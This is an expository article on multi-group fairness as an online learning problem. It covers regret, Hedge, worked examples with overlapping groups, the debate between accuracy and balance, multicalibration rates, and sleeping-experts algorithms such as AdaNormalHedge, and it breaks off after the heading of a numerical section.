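# Low regret on many overlapping groups at once: multi-group fairness as an online learning problem

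## Predicting in sequence for groups that overlap

Multi-group fairness is a requirement on programs that make predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or what a patient's care will cost next year. The program should predict well over the whole population and also on each group in a collection that the designer fixes beforehand. Predicting well on a group means doing about as well as the best rule for that group from an agreed set of prediction rules. The groups may overlap, since the same patient can be a woman and a smoker. In the online version, people arrive one at a time, and the program's predictions count while it is still learning.

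Many definitions of fairness instead require balance between groups, such as equal approval rates. Blum and Lykouris (2019), who posed the online problem in *Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts*, thought balance was the wrong aim where each group mainly wants accurate predictions. A student benefits from a place in an honors class only if they can cope with the work, and a microloan can harm a borrower who fails to repay it. A hospital with too little data to treat a minority well could achieve balance by deliberately treating the majority worse, which hardly anyone would call fair. Under their definition, a rule is unfair to a group if some other available rule does significantly better on that group, so making another group's predictions worse does not make the rule fairer.

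### One round at a time

The process runs for T rounds, with one person in each. Round t goes as follows:

1. A person's features x_t arrive: age, income, medical history, whatever is on file. They determine which groups the person belongs to.
2. The learner, meaning the program, issues a prediction ŷ_t, possibly with the help of a random draw.
3. The outcome y_t comes to light.
4. The learner incurs a loss ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t), a number between 0 and 1, and carries what it has seen into later rounds.

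For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the total loss is the number of mistakes. For a quantity such as medical costs, the loss can be squared error, suitably scaled. Step 3 assumes that the outcome is observed whatever the prediction was. This assumption fails in lending when an applicant is denied a loan, because the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid it.

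The protocol does not require later people to resemble earlier ones, and the theory even lets an adversary choose both the features and the outcomes. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives spam filtering as a natural case, because spammers change their messages to get past the filter. Hospitals and lenders rarely face such an adversary, but a guarantee that holds against one also covers a population that drifts in ways nobody modelled.

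The adversary's one limitation is that it cannot foresee the learner's random draws. If the learner were deterministic, an adversary could work out each prediction in advance and pick the opposite outcome. The learner would then be wrong in all T rounds, while either "always yes" or "always no" would be wrong in at most half of them. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) notes that with K options in each round, any deterministic learner has some sequence on which it incurs the full loss every time, although the best option's total loss is at most T/K. Learners in this field therefore randomize, and the bounds mostly concern their expected loss.

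### Regret, overall and on a group

An adversary can also make the outcomes coin flips, which no learner can predict. A low total loss is therefore too much to promise, and the theory measures the learner against a benchmark. The benchmark is a hypothesis class H, a set of fixed prediction rules, each of which (a hypothesis h) maps features to a prediction. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the single best hypothesis, chosen in hindsight with all the outcomes known:

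Reg = Σ ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) − min over h in H of Σ ℓ(h(x_t), y_t)

Both sums run over rounds 1 to T. *Oracle Efficient Algorithms for Groupwise Regret* (Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2023) follows the standard usage, in which a no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than T. The algorithm's regret per round then approaches zero, or falls below it, as T grows.

Group regret applies the same comparison to part of the population. Let G be the family of groups, and for a group g in G let g(x_t) be 1 if the person in round t belongs to g and 0 if not. Then

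Reg(g) = Σ g(x_t) ℓ(ŷ_t, y_t) − min over h in H of Σ g(x_t) ℓ(h(x_t), y_t)

Only the T_g rounds with a member of g contribute to either sum. The minimum is taken separately for each group, so different groups may have different best hypotheses. But the learner makes only one prediction ŷ_t per person, and it counts toward the regret of every group that person belongs to.

Choosing one member of H is therefore not enough in general. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that the best rule for one group may do badly on another, so the predictor that satisfies all groups is usually a combination from outside the class. A combination can also beat every single hypothesis on a group, which makes the regret on that group negative.

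### Hedge, when there is only one group

If the only group is the whole population, a good solution has existed since the 1990s. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) introduced the algorithm, Hedge, with the example of a gambler who divides a fixed stake among friends according to how well each has been betting. Hedge extends the earlier "weighted majority" method of Littlestone and Warmuth. Each of N hypotheses starts with weight 1/N. In every round the learner follows one hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and then multiplies each weight by β raised to the power of that hypothesis's loss, where β is a number a little below 1. The proof bounds the total weight from above and below. Let L be the learner's total expected loss and L* the loss of the best hypothesis. A round with expected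 loss r multiplies the total weight by at most 1 − (1 − β)r, so after T rounds the total is at most e^(−(1−β)L). The total is also at least the best hypothesis's own weight, which is β^(L*)/N. Combining the two bounds and taking logarithms gives L ≤ (L* ln(1/β) + ln N)/(1 − β). If η = 1 − β is small, the right-hand side is roughly L* + ηL*/2 + (ln N)/η, and since L* is at most T, the regret is at most about ηT/2 + (ln N)/η. The first term comes from reacting to noise and the second from being slow to find the best of N rules. An η of order √((ln N)/T) balances them and leaves regret of order √(T log N), or √(T log|H|) when the N rules are the class H. The argument assumes nothing about where the losses came from, so the bound holds even against an adversary that sees the learner's current probabilities before choosing the losses.

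*Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) bounds expected regret by at most √(2T log|H|) for T rounds and a hypothesis class H. Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 37 extra mistakes with two hypotheses and about 166 with a million, so the bound grows slowly with the size of the class. Over 100,000 rounds with a million hypotheses, it is about 1,660, or fewer than two extra mistakes per hundred people.

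The rate cannot improve in the worst case. Suppose each of K hypotheses incurs a loss of 0 or 1 in every round, decided by its own fair coin toss. After T rounds, any learner has an expected total loss of T/2, but the best of the K hypotheses in hindsight has a loss of about T/2 − √(½ T ln K). Every learner therefore has an expected regret of about √(½ T ln K). *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) reports that if η shrinks over the rounds, the same rate holds at every T at once, so the learner doesn't need to know T in advance.

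### A thousand people in two groups

An example with 1,000 people shows why this is not enough for groups. There are two groups, A and B, and the class has two hypotheses, "always yes" and "always no".

| Part of the population | People | True outcome | Errors of "always yes" | Errors of "always no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 400 | yes | 0 | 400 |
| Only in B | 400 | no | 400 | 0 |
| In both | 200 | yes | 0 | 200 |
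| Everyone | 1,000 | | 400 | 600 |
| Group A | 600 | | 0 | 600 |
| Group B | 600 | | 400 | 200 |

The best single rule overall is "always yes", with 400 errors. A learner that predicts yes for everyone therefore has zero overall regret, which is the ordinary standard. Its regret on group A is also zero. But all 400 errors fall on members of B, for whom "always no" would have made only 200. The learner's regret on B is 400 − 200 = 200, or an average of one third of a mistake for each of the group's 600 members.

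More data does not reduce the regret per member of B. With ten times as many people in the same proportions, the regret on B is 2,000, still a third of a mistake per member. Hedge, run on the whole population, is guaranteed to make at most about 437 expected errors, but the guarantee does not specify which people they affect. *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) describes a version of this problem with a small group and a large one, each with its own nearly perfect linear rule. The large group's rule can satisfy the usual objective on its own, because the small group hardly affects the average. That rule fails when each group has its own benchmark, because the small group's own rule does much better on that group.

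One remedy is to give each group its own learner. In the example, A's learner will settle on yes and B's on no. This works for the 800 people who belong to only one group, but each of the other 200 receives two conflicting predictions, and the program has to issue a single prediction.

- If B's learner decides, all 200 predictions are wrong. Group A now has 200 errors where "always yes" would have made none, so its regret is 200.
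- If A's learner decides, nobody gets a wrong prediction. The regret is 0 on A and −200 on B.
- If a fair coin decides, the expected number of errors is 100, and the regret is 100 on A and −100 on B.

So here the program should follow A's learner in the overlap, but no general principle could have shown this without the outcomes. If the 200 shared outcomes were no instead of yes, B's learner would be the right one to follow, and following A's would leave B with a regret of 200. Knowing the group sizes and error rates may not be enough either. Hsu (2023), in *Algorithms for multi-group learning*, observes that what to do in an overlap can depend on how many people are in it, which figures for each group separately do not show. An online learner starts with none of this information and has to learn which group's learner to follow as it goes. One way to do that is to use sleeping experts, which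 give predictions only in some rounds.

The difficulty disappears when the groups are disjoint. Each person is then handled by at most one learner, so each group's regret is its own learner's regret, which Hedge keeps to order √(T_g log|H|). Acharya and colleagues cover this case in a footnote. Hsu adds that nested groups, where any two are either disjoint or one contains the other, are nearly as easy.

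When there are only a few groups, one can also divide the population into cells of people with identical memberships and run a separate learner in each. This works very well in the example, which has three cells, but the number of cells can double with each additional group. Ten groups can produce 1,024 cells, more than the number of people in the example (1,000), and a learner that sees only one person learns nothing useful. Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that the corresponding method on a fixed data set does poorly when there are many groups. The regret bound for the sleeping-experts method, by contrast, depends only on the logarithm of the number of groups.

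### From one group to one group per person

The family G determines how demanding the guarantee is, and *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning* (Deng, Hsu and Liu, 2024) describes the two extremes. If everyone is in a single group, group regret is ordinary regret and has the weakness shown in the example. If each person is a separate group, the learner has to match the best hypothesis for each individual. When H contains both "always yes" and "always no", one of them is right about any given person, so the regret on that person is 1 after a mistake and 0 otherwise. Small regret on every group would then require making almost no mistakes. If nobody appears twice, the learner also has no later round in which to use what it learned about a person.

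The useful families lie in between, with groups large enough to learn from, but they can still contain very many groups. Suppose people have ten yes-or-no attributes, and fixing the values of any subset of them defines a group. That makes 3^10 = 59,049 groups, and each person belongs to 2^10 = 1,024 of them. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) treats families with too many groups to list as the typical case, and gives all small decision trees over a patient's features as one example.

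One reason to use so many groups is that the group that matters may not be known beforehand. Deng and colleagues mention medical data sets that include both healthy and sick patients because that was convenient, while the eventual use concerns only the sick patients whom an intervention might help. A rich enough family of groups will contain a good approximation to that subset even if nobody specified it in advance.

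### Oracles and VC dimension

Large classes cause two separate problems, one of computation and one of statistics, and the field has a standard device for each.

Hedge keeps a weight for every hypothesis, which is impossible when there are infinitely many, as with all linear rules over a patient's features. Theorists therefore often assume an optimization oracle, a subroutine that takes a list of weighted examples and returns the member of the class with the smallest total weighted loss, exactly or within a small error. For a hypothesis class, this means fitting a model to data, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it makes a modest number of such calls and otherwise runs in reasonable time. For many classes, however, the fitting problem is intractable in the worst case. Deng and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that heuristics such as stochastic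 gradient descent seem to solve the instances that come up in practice. This defence is reasonable but empirical, so the practical relevance of the theorems also depends on how well those heuristics work.

The statistical problem is that log|H| is infinite when H is. Many infinite classes still have a finite VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which measures a class's richness by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "yes if income is above c", one for each number c, have d = 1 although there are infinitely many of them. A single applicant can get either label, depending on c, but no c gives yes to the poorer of two applicants and no to the richer. Labeling d points in every way takes 2^d different rules, so a finite class of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N. This is why d can often replace the logarithm when who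 arrives is at least partly random. A family of groups also has a VC dimension, since each group is a yes-or-no rule about membership. Okoroafor's bounds on how much data a learner needs, for example, grow with the sum of the VC dimensions of the hypothesis class and the family of groups, and don't depend on the number of groups or hypotheses.

### Where the problem came from

The idea of a predictor that abstains outside its specialty dates from 1997. Blum (1997), in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, used it to predict the details of meetings in a user's calendar. He built a "specialist" for each pair of conditions, such as a meeting with a graduate student, which predicted only when both conditions held. On 1,685 events from one user, the specialists' weighted vote got the location right 75% of the time, against 64% for the decision-tree system then in use.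 The same year, Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, developed a general theory in which an adversary decides which specialists can predict in each round. Some twenty years later, Blum and Lykouris gave the online problem its present form by treating a rule proposed for a demographic group as a specialist that predicts for the group's members and abstains for everyone else.

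Rothblum and Yona then formulated the batch version, where the learner receives all its data at once and must output a single predictor that is nearly as good on every group as the best hypothesis for that group. For finite classes, the amount of data their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and hypotheses. They also warned that the guarantee is only as strong as the choice of G and H, which is equally true online. A decision-maker who wanted to discriminate against a group could delete the features that would let it appear in G, or fill H with rules that are all bad for it. The learner could then have low regret on every group in G and still serve that group badly.

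## Choosing which guarantee to ask for on each group

Before fixing G and H, a designer has to decide which guarantee the program should give each group. One option is low group regret. Another is balance, which requires some rate, such as the share of good applicants the program rejects, to be the same in every group. A third is to require predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within each group. Balance usually conflicts with the other two unless the predictor is perfect, so it makes sense to choose among them first.

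### Accuracy or balance

The simplest kind of balance is equal approval rates, or demographic parity. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in another. Even a perfect predictor would violate it if the groups repay at different rates. They propose equalized odds instead, which requires all groups to have the same false positive rate (the share of actual negatives predicted positive) and the same false negative rate (the share of actual positives predicted negative). A weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people whose true outcome is favorable, so that applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. A perfect predictor satisfies both versions.

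Real predictors are imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts a famous dispute about the consequences, over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that the program wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. But black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Computer scientists then proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program can almost never have both equal error rates and scores that mean the same thing for each group.

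An invented example shows how the conflict arises. A program gives each defendant from two districts a high or low score and flags the high scorers. In each district, 60% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers reoffend.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| High scores | 50 | 25 |
| Low scores | 50 | 75 |
| Reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| False positives | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
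| False negatives | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| All errors | 30 | 25 |

If H consists of the rules that use only the score, the program has zero regret on both districts, since no such rule makes fewer than 30 errors in the North or 25 in the South. The two districts' false positive rates are still far apart. To bring the North's rate down to 14% without better information, the program would have to flag only three in seven of the North's high scorers, chosen at random. This would raise total errors in the North from 30 to about 36 and benefit nobody in the South.

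Blum and Lykouris object to this kind of result when each group wants accurate predictions. They also defend low regret in terms of the groups' incentives. Suppose a group considers leaving to set up its own lending agency, for example, and would use the best rule in H for that group. If the group's regret grows more slowly than its membership, the average benefit of leaving shrinks toward zero. A balance requirement does not guarantee this, and the North in the example could cut its errors from 36 to 30 by leaving.

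But not everyone in the North would want to leave. Random flagging cuts the number of people wrongly flagged there from 20 to about 9, and if a flag means jail, those people have good reason to prefer random flagging. Blum and Lykouris accept that balance has a place when the designer's interests conflict with those of the people affected, and they give criminal justice as an example. So the case for accuracy is strong for a medical diagnosis, where patient and hospital want the same thing, and much weaker for bail.

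The hospital that treats the majority worse for the sake of balance is levelling down, and real systems can do the same. A 2022 settlement requires Meta to keep the gender and estimated racial mix of the audience for most housing ads close to that of the users eligible to see them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta can comply by showing an ad less often to the group that sees it most. They ran paired campaigns for the same ads with and without Meta's balancing system. The system reduced the imbalance, but the ads reached fewer people and cost more per person. These losses were avoidable. When Imana and colleagues instead split each ad's budget between groups, more people in every group saw the ads than under Meta's system, at a lower cost.

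A designer can also directly rule out levelling down. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group: how well off the group would be with no fairness requirement. If "well off" means few errors, this would forbid both the random flagging in the North and adding errors in the South, so the two districts could reach equal rates only through a better score.

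Defenders of balance may welcome that consequence. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds moves the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data and features. Low group regret doesn't create that incentive. If the available features are poor predictors for a group, every rule in H will do badly on it, and a learner that does equally badly meets the guarantee. The incentive to collect better data is probably the best argument for balance, but it works only if the decision maker can get such data and can't satisfy the requirement more easily by levelling down.

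Other defenders appeal to equal concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view of Babic and Johnson King that a fair actor cares equally about every group, and that different ratios of false positives to false negatives are evidence of unequal care. In the example the ratio is 20 to 10 in the North and 10 to 15 in the South, although the program treats equal scores equally. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, concludes more cautiously that unequal ratios are a reason to suspect unfairness but do not constitute it. Lazar and Stone's view is closer to group regret, since they call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Low regret rules out such improvements only when they come from a single rule in H.

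### What low regret leaves open

Suppose H contains only "always yes" and "always no". In one group, 95% of outcomes are yes. In another, half are yes, and a blood test that neither rule uses would reveal which ones. A learner can have zero regret on both groups while making errors on 5% of the first and 50% of the second, even if nobody chose H to favor the first group. If the designer adds a rule based on the blood test, the same predictions have a regret of half the second group's size. Reporting each group's loss alongside its regret is therefore useful, since high loss with low regret suggests that the rules or the features are inadequate.

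Better rules can't always solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "evidentiary unfairness", where disadvantaged people have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. A poor applicant who would repay a loan may have no way to show it. The recorded outcomes may also be wrong, and then low regret means only that the learner predicts the records well.

Small groups get a weak guarantee even when H is good. The standard bound is of order √(T_g log N), where N is the number of group-rule pairs. Ignoring constants, with a million pairs this allows about 37 extra mistakes on a group of 100, and about 370 on a group of 10,000, which is fewer than four per hundred members.

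### Error rates that two groups cannot both have

Plain error counts also don't distinguish false positives from false negatives. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, "always healthy" is wrong only 1% of the time but misses every case. A natural fix is to score the predictions on each group by the average of the false positive and false negative rates, which is 1/2 for "always healthy". This average need not be equal across groups. It only has to be close, on each group, to that of the best rule for that group. Blum and Lykouris proved that even this can be impossible when groups overlap.

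Their example has two groups, A and B, each with 80% of its members outside the other. With 100 members in each group, the numbers are:

| Part of the population | People | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in A | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| In both | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Only in B | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The outcomes in the overlap are coin flips, so no feature helps predict them. A's own rule predicts positive for people only in A and negative in the overlap. It produces no false positives in A and misses 10 of A's 90 positives, so its false positive and false negative rates average (0 + 1/9)/2 = 1/18. B's own rule predicts negative for people only in B and positive in the overlap. Its error rates on B also average 1/18, by the same calculation.

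The program has to use one rule for the overlap. Suppose it predicts positive there with probability p and makes no mistakes elsewhere.

- All 10 of A's negatives are in the overlap, so A's false positive rate is p. Its false negative rate is 10(1 − p)/90 = (1 − p)/9. The average is (1 + 8p)/18.
- All 10 of B's positives are in the overlap, so B's false negative rate is 1 − p. Its false positive rate is 10p/90 = p/9. The average is (9 − 8p)/18.

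The two averages add up to 10/18 whatever p is, so at least one group has an average of 5/18 or more, five times what its own rule achieves. The best compromise, p = 1/2, gives both groups 5/18. Mistakes outside the overlap would only raise the averages, and more data would not help, because the calculation already assumes full knowledge of the population. Blum and Lykouris add that similar conflicts arise if the average is replaced by the larger of the two rates, or by any fixed weighting that gives some weight to both. Disjoint groups do not conflict, because the program can use each group's own rule.

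The groups conflict because the same mistake affects their error rates by different amounts. Negatives are rare in A, so a false positive in the overlap adds 1/10 to A's false positive rate, while a false negative adds only 1/90 to its false negative rate. These amounts are reversed in B. A is therefore better off if the program predicts negative for everyone in the overlap, and B is better off if it predicts positive.

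Using the plain error rate avoids this. Any prediction in the overlap is wrong half the time, so the expected number of errors in each group is 10 per 100 members at every value of p, the same as under the group's own rule. If 70% of the shared outcomes were positive, predicting positive would be better for both groups. A mistake about a shared person adds one error to each group's total, so predicting the likelier outcome for every person minimizes expected errors on all groups at once. An online learner doesn't know these probabilities, but the groups' objectives are still compatible.

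Rothblum and Yona determined which other losses have this property. Assuming that each person considered alone always has a unique best prediction, a loss lets a predictor satisfy every possible collection of groups exactly when that best prediction depends only on the person's features and outcome probability. The condition is needed because a collection can include each person as a separate group, along with the whole population. If the best predictions for the population differ from the best ones for its members considered alone, no predictor can satisfy all of these groups.

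Any loss that averages individual losses, each computed using one fixed rule, passes this test. A hospital that worries about missed cases can therefore assign a loss of 1 to a missed case and 0.05 to a false alarm, as long as it uses the same values in every group. A loss that combines accuracy with a penalty for treating similar people differently can fail, because a person may resemble the other members of one group but not those of another. Calibration passes even though it is not an average of individual losses, because predicting everyone's true probability is calibrated on every group.

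### Multicalibration and its relation to regret

A predictor is calibrated if, among all the people for whom it predicts 0.8, about 80% have the outcome. This is a weak requirement by itself. As *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes, a predictor can meet it by giving everyone the population average. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in G. For a group g and a predicted probability v, let

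B(v, g) = Σ g(x_t)(p_t − y_t), summed over the rounds in which p_t = v

where p_t is the prediction and y_t is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The calibration error on g is the sum of |B(v, g)| over all the values v that the learner used, and the multicalibration error is the largest such sum over the groups. Suppose 500 people have a 20% rate of illness and another 500 have a 60% rate. Predicting 0.4 for everyone has no calibration error overall, because 400 of the 1,000 fall ill. But it overstates the number of cases by 100 in the first group and understates it by 100 in the second, so the multicalibration error is 100.

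Multicalibration over G does not imply low group regret. In a group of 1,000 people where all 500 smokers fall ill and none of the 500 non-smokers do, predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated on the group. Making the same decision for everyone with that prediction leads to 500 mistakes, while deciding "yes" only for smokers leads to none.

The missing condition is calibration on the smokers and the non-smokers separately. Acharya and colleagues note that multicalibration over combinations of groups and hypotheses does give low group regret. To see why for yes-or-no rules, suppose the program decides yes whenever p_t is at least 1/2, and compare it with a rule h on a group g. Consider the members of g for whom h predicts yes but p_t was some v below 1/2. If the actual share of yes outcomes among them is v, the program makes fewer mistakes on them than h does. So h can make fewer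 mistakes than the program only if the actual share exceeds v, and then by at most 2|B|, where B is the calibration gap for these people. The same holds where h predicts no and the program decides yes. The regret on g is therefore at most 4α if the calibration error is at most α on every set of the form "in g, and h predicts yes" or "in g, and h predicts no".

Low regret can be hard to achieve this way. For example, Acharya and colleagues point out that combining linear rules with groups produces highly non-linear functions, for which they knew of no suitable online regret bounds. Large families of groups make either guarantee harder to achieve, because even finding a group on which the program performs badly can be computationally hard.

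### What calibration costs

Multicalibration error per round also shrinks more slowly than regret per round. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that a total error of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable in general. This lower bound matches the error of the best known algorithms up to logarithmic factors. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Guarantee | Order of the error | At T = 1,000,000 |
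|---|---|---|
| Low group regret | √T | 1,000 |
| Calibration without groups | at least T^0.544, at most slightly below T^(2/3) | about 1,800 to 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, fixed number of groups based on features | same as calibration without groups | about 1,800 to 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, about log³ T groups based on features | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Multicalibration, three groups that may depend on predictions | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |

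The proof for three groups uses people whose features reveal their true outcome probability, which takes about T^(1/3) different values between 1/4 and 3/4. A learner could predict that probability. Each value then occurs about T^(2/3) times, and chance alone leaves a gap of about T^(1/3) between the predicted and actual number of yeses. These T^(1/3) gaps add up to about T^(2/3). Without groups, a learner can do slightly better by shifting some predictions so that errors cancel. The three groups prevent this by separating the rounds in which the prediction is well above the truth, well below it, or close to it. The difficulty comes from letting group membership depend on the prediction, not from overlap, since the three groups are disjoint.

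Ordinary demographic groups depend only on features. If there are few of them, the learner can run a separate calibration algorithm in each of the cells described earlier, and the T^(2/3) lower bound does not apply. This improves the rate only slightly, because the best known rate for plain calibration is barely below T^(2/3). The improvement disappears when the number of groups grows like log³ T, and a designer who wants multicalibration to imply low regret increases that number by needing sets for every pair of a group and a rule.

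The √T rate for regret is available much more widely. In *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022) derive both this rate and a multicalibration algorithm from a general method that keeps many running totals low at once. Okoroafor proves a bound of the √T type for families too large to list when people arrive independently. Lee and colleagues also count both guarantees among the few fairness notions that involve no trade-off with overall accuracy, so the drawback of multicalibration is that it needs more data.

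Reaching an average error of 1% takes about 10,000 rounds at the √T rate and about a million at the T^(2/3) rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. Collecting all the data in advance does not help much. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that a batch learner needs about 1/ε³ examples for a multicalibration error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for plain calibration, when the number of groups can grow with the accuracy required.

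### When a user needs probabilities

The extra data is worth collecting when the program informs decisions that other people make. One doctor may start a treatment when the risk exceeds 10%, and another, more worried about side effects, only above 30%. If a prediction of 0.2 really means 35% among older women, the second doctor will wrongly leave them untreated. Low regret for one fixed yes-or-no decision would not reveal this. Hospitals that add up predicted risks to plan staff or budgets also need the totals to be right for each group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* lists training one predictor that serves many loss functions among the uses of multicalibration.

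Some philosophers regard calibration as a requirement of fairness in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden argues that without calibration, the same score is different evidence about members of different groups. Hu replies that a score calibrated for men and women, or for black and white people, will still be miscalibrated for some other group unless it is perfectly accurate. Multicalibration over a rich family of groups reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Hellman objects that whether scores mean the same thing for each group concerns what to believe about people, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. In the two districts, for example, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the false positive rates are 33% and 14%.

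If the program makes a single kind of decision and its costs are known, low group regret is usually enough. Suppose a default costs a lender five times as much as turning away a customer who would have repaid. The designer can set the loss to 1 for a default and 0.2 for a lost customer, so approval is the better choice when the chance of repayment is above 5/6. The learner then only has to tell whether each applicant's chance is above or below 5/6, and doesn't need to distinguish a 90% chance from a 99% one.

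## When groups and prediction rules can both be listed: sleeping experts

Low group regret is easiest to achieve when G and H are both small enough for a computer to list every group-hypothesis pair. Blum and Lykouris handle this case with sleeping experts. In each round, only some experts are "awake" and give a prediction. The learner may follow only those experts, and an expert's performance counts only in the rounds when it is awake.

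### One expert for each group and hypothesis

The construction works as follows:

1. For every group g and every hypothesis h, create an expert (g, h). It is awake when the person belongs to g, and it then recommends h(x_t).
2. For every hypothesis, create one more expert that is awake in every round. These experts take care of regret on the whole population.
3. When a person arrives, look up their groups and wake the matching experts. A sleeping-experts algorithm gives each awake expert a probability, and the learner draws one and issues its prediction.
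4. Once the outcome is known, work out the loss of every awake expert and update its record.

Each hypothesis therefore has several copies with separate records. Separate records are needed because a hypothesis such as "always no" may do well on one group and badly on another. The total number of experts is N = |H| × (|G| + 1). Blum and Lykouris also let each group have its own list of hypotheses, which the group itself or an outside body might propose. N is then the combined length of all the lists.

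The learner's sleeping regret against the expert (g, h) is

SleepReg(g, h) = Σ g(x_t) (ℓ̂_t − ℓ(h(x_t), y_t))

where ℓ̂_t is the learner's expected loss in round t. The factor g(x_t) appears because the expert is awake exactly when a member of g arrives. The hypothesis with the smallest total loss on g gives the largest sleeping regret, and that largest value is the (expected) group regret Reg(g). An algorithm that keeps sleeping regret low against every expert therefore keeps regret low on every group. Overlaps need no special rule, since a person in two groups simply wakes both groups' experts.

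The sleeping regret has to grow with the number of rounds in which the expert is awake, not with T. Sun and colleagues describe the shortcomings of early methods. Running an ordinary algorithm such as Hedge and assigning every sleeping expert the learner's own loss gives a bound of order √(T log N). With a million people and a billion experts, that allows about 4,550 extra mistakes on a group of 100. In 2007 Blum and Mansour achieved √(T_g log N) by giving each expert its own learning rate, but the right rate depends on how often the expert will be awake, which the learner doesn't know in advance.

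### How AdaNormalHedge sets the weights

AdaNormalHedge, which Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, introduced, has no learning rate to set. Blum and Lykouris consider it probably the most effective algorithm for the purpose. It keeps two numbers for each expert. R is the learner's regret against the expert so far, and C is the sum of the absolute values of the same round-by-round differences. Both start at 0 and stay fixed while the expert sleeps. They enter a potential function Φ and a weight w:

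Φ(R, C) = exp(max(0, R)² / 3C), with Φ(0, 0) = 1

w(R, C) = ½ (Φ(R + 1, C + 1) − Φ(R − 1, C + 1))

The learner follows each awake expert with probability proportional to its weight. A positive R means the learner would have done better by following this expert, so the weight increases with R. A large C dampens this effect, so the algorithm needs no learning rate. If R is −1 or less, both potentials equal 1, so the weight is zero. When every awake expert has zero weight, the learner in Blum and Lykouris's algorithm chooses among them uniformly at random.

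The earlier example with groups A and B and the rules "always yes" and "always no" has six experts: two for A, two for B and two that are always awake. Suppose the first person belongs to both groups. All six experts are awake with the same weight, ½(e^(1/3) − 1) ≈ 0.198, so the learner says "yes" with probability 0.5. The outcome is yes. The learner's expected loss was 0.5, so the "yes" experts now have R = 0.5 and C = 0.5, while the "no" experts have R = −0.5 and C = 0.5. Their new weights are:

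- "yes": ½(e^(1.5²/4.5) − 1) ≈ 0.324
- "no": ½(e^(0.5²/4.5) − 1) ≈ 0.029

The next person in both groups would get "yes" with probability 0.324/(0.324 + 0.029), or about 0.92.

Suppose instead that the second person belongs only to B. A's experts sleep, and the other four also give "yes" a probability of 0.92. This time the outcome is no. Each of the four awake experts has now been wrong once, so they all have the same regret, about 0.42. But C is 0.58 for the "yes" experts and 1.42 for the "no" experts, because the learner's prediction was close to "yes" and far from "no". The weights become 0.264 and 0.160. A's experts keep the weights they had. The prediction for the third person now depends on their groups:

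| Third person belongs to | Awake experts | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | A's and the always-awake ones | 0.76 |
| Both | All six | 0.71 |
| Only B | B's and the always-awake ones | 0.62 |

When predictions are numbers and the loss is convex, such as squared error on medical costs, the learner can predict the weighted average of the awake experts' recommendations instead of drawing one at random. By convexity, the loss of this average is at most the weighted average of those experts' losses.

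### Where the bound comes from

The proof follows the average potential over all N experts, which starts at 1. When an expert's regret changes by r in a round, Luo and Schapire show that its potential grows by at most

w(R, C) r + 3|r| / (2(C + 1))

The learner's expected loss is the weighted average of the awake experts' losses, so the weighted differences from that average, w(R, C) r, sum to zero over those experts. Sleeping experts have r = 0 and contribute nothing. The remaining terms add at most (3/2)(1 + ln(1 + C)) for each expert over the whole run, so the average potential never exceeds M = 5/2 + (3/2) ln(1 + T).

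If the average of N potentials is at most M, no single one can exceed NM. For an expert with positive regret this means exp(R²/3C) ≤ NM, or R ≤ √(3C ln(NM)). An expert for group g is awake in T_g rounds and its regret changes by at most 1 in each, so C is at most T_g. Hence

Reg(g) ≤ √(3 T_g (ln N + ln M))

For a million rounds, ln M is only about 3, so the bound is of order √(T_g log N). The always-awake experts give the same bound for the whole population, with T in place of T_g. The argument holds however people arrive and however outcomes are generated.

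### What the bound is worth in numbers

Take a billion experts, roughly what a thousand groups and a million hypotheses produce, and a million rounds.

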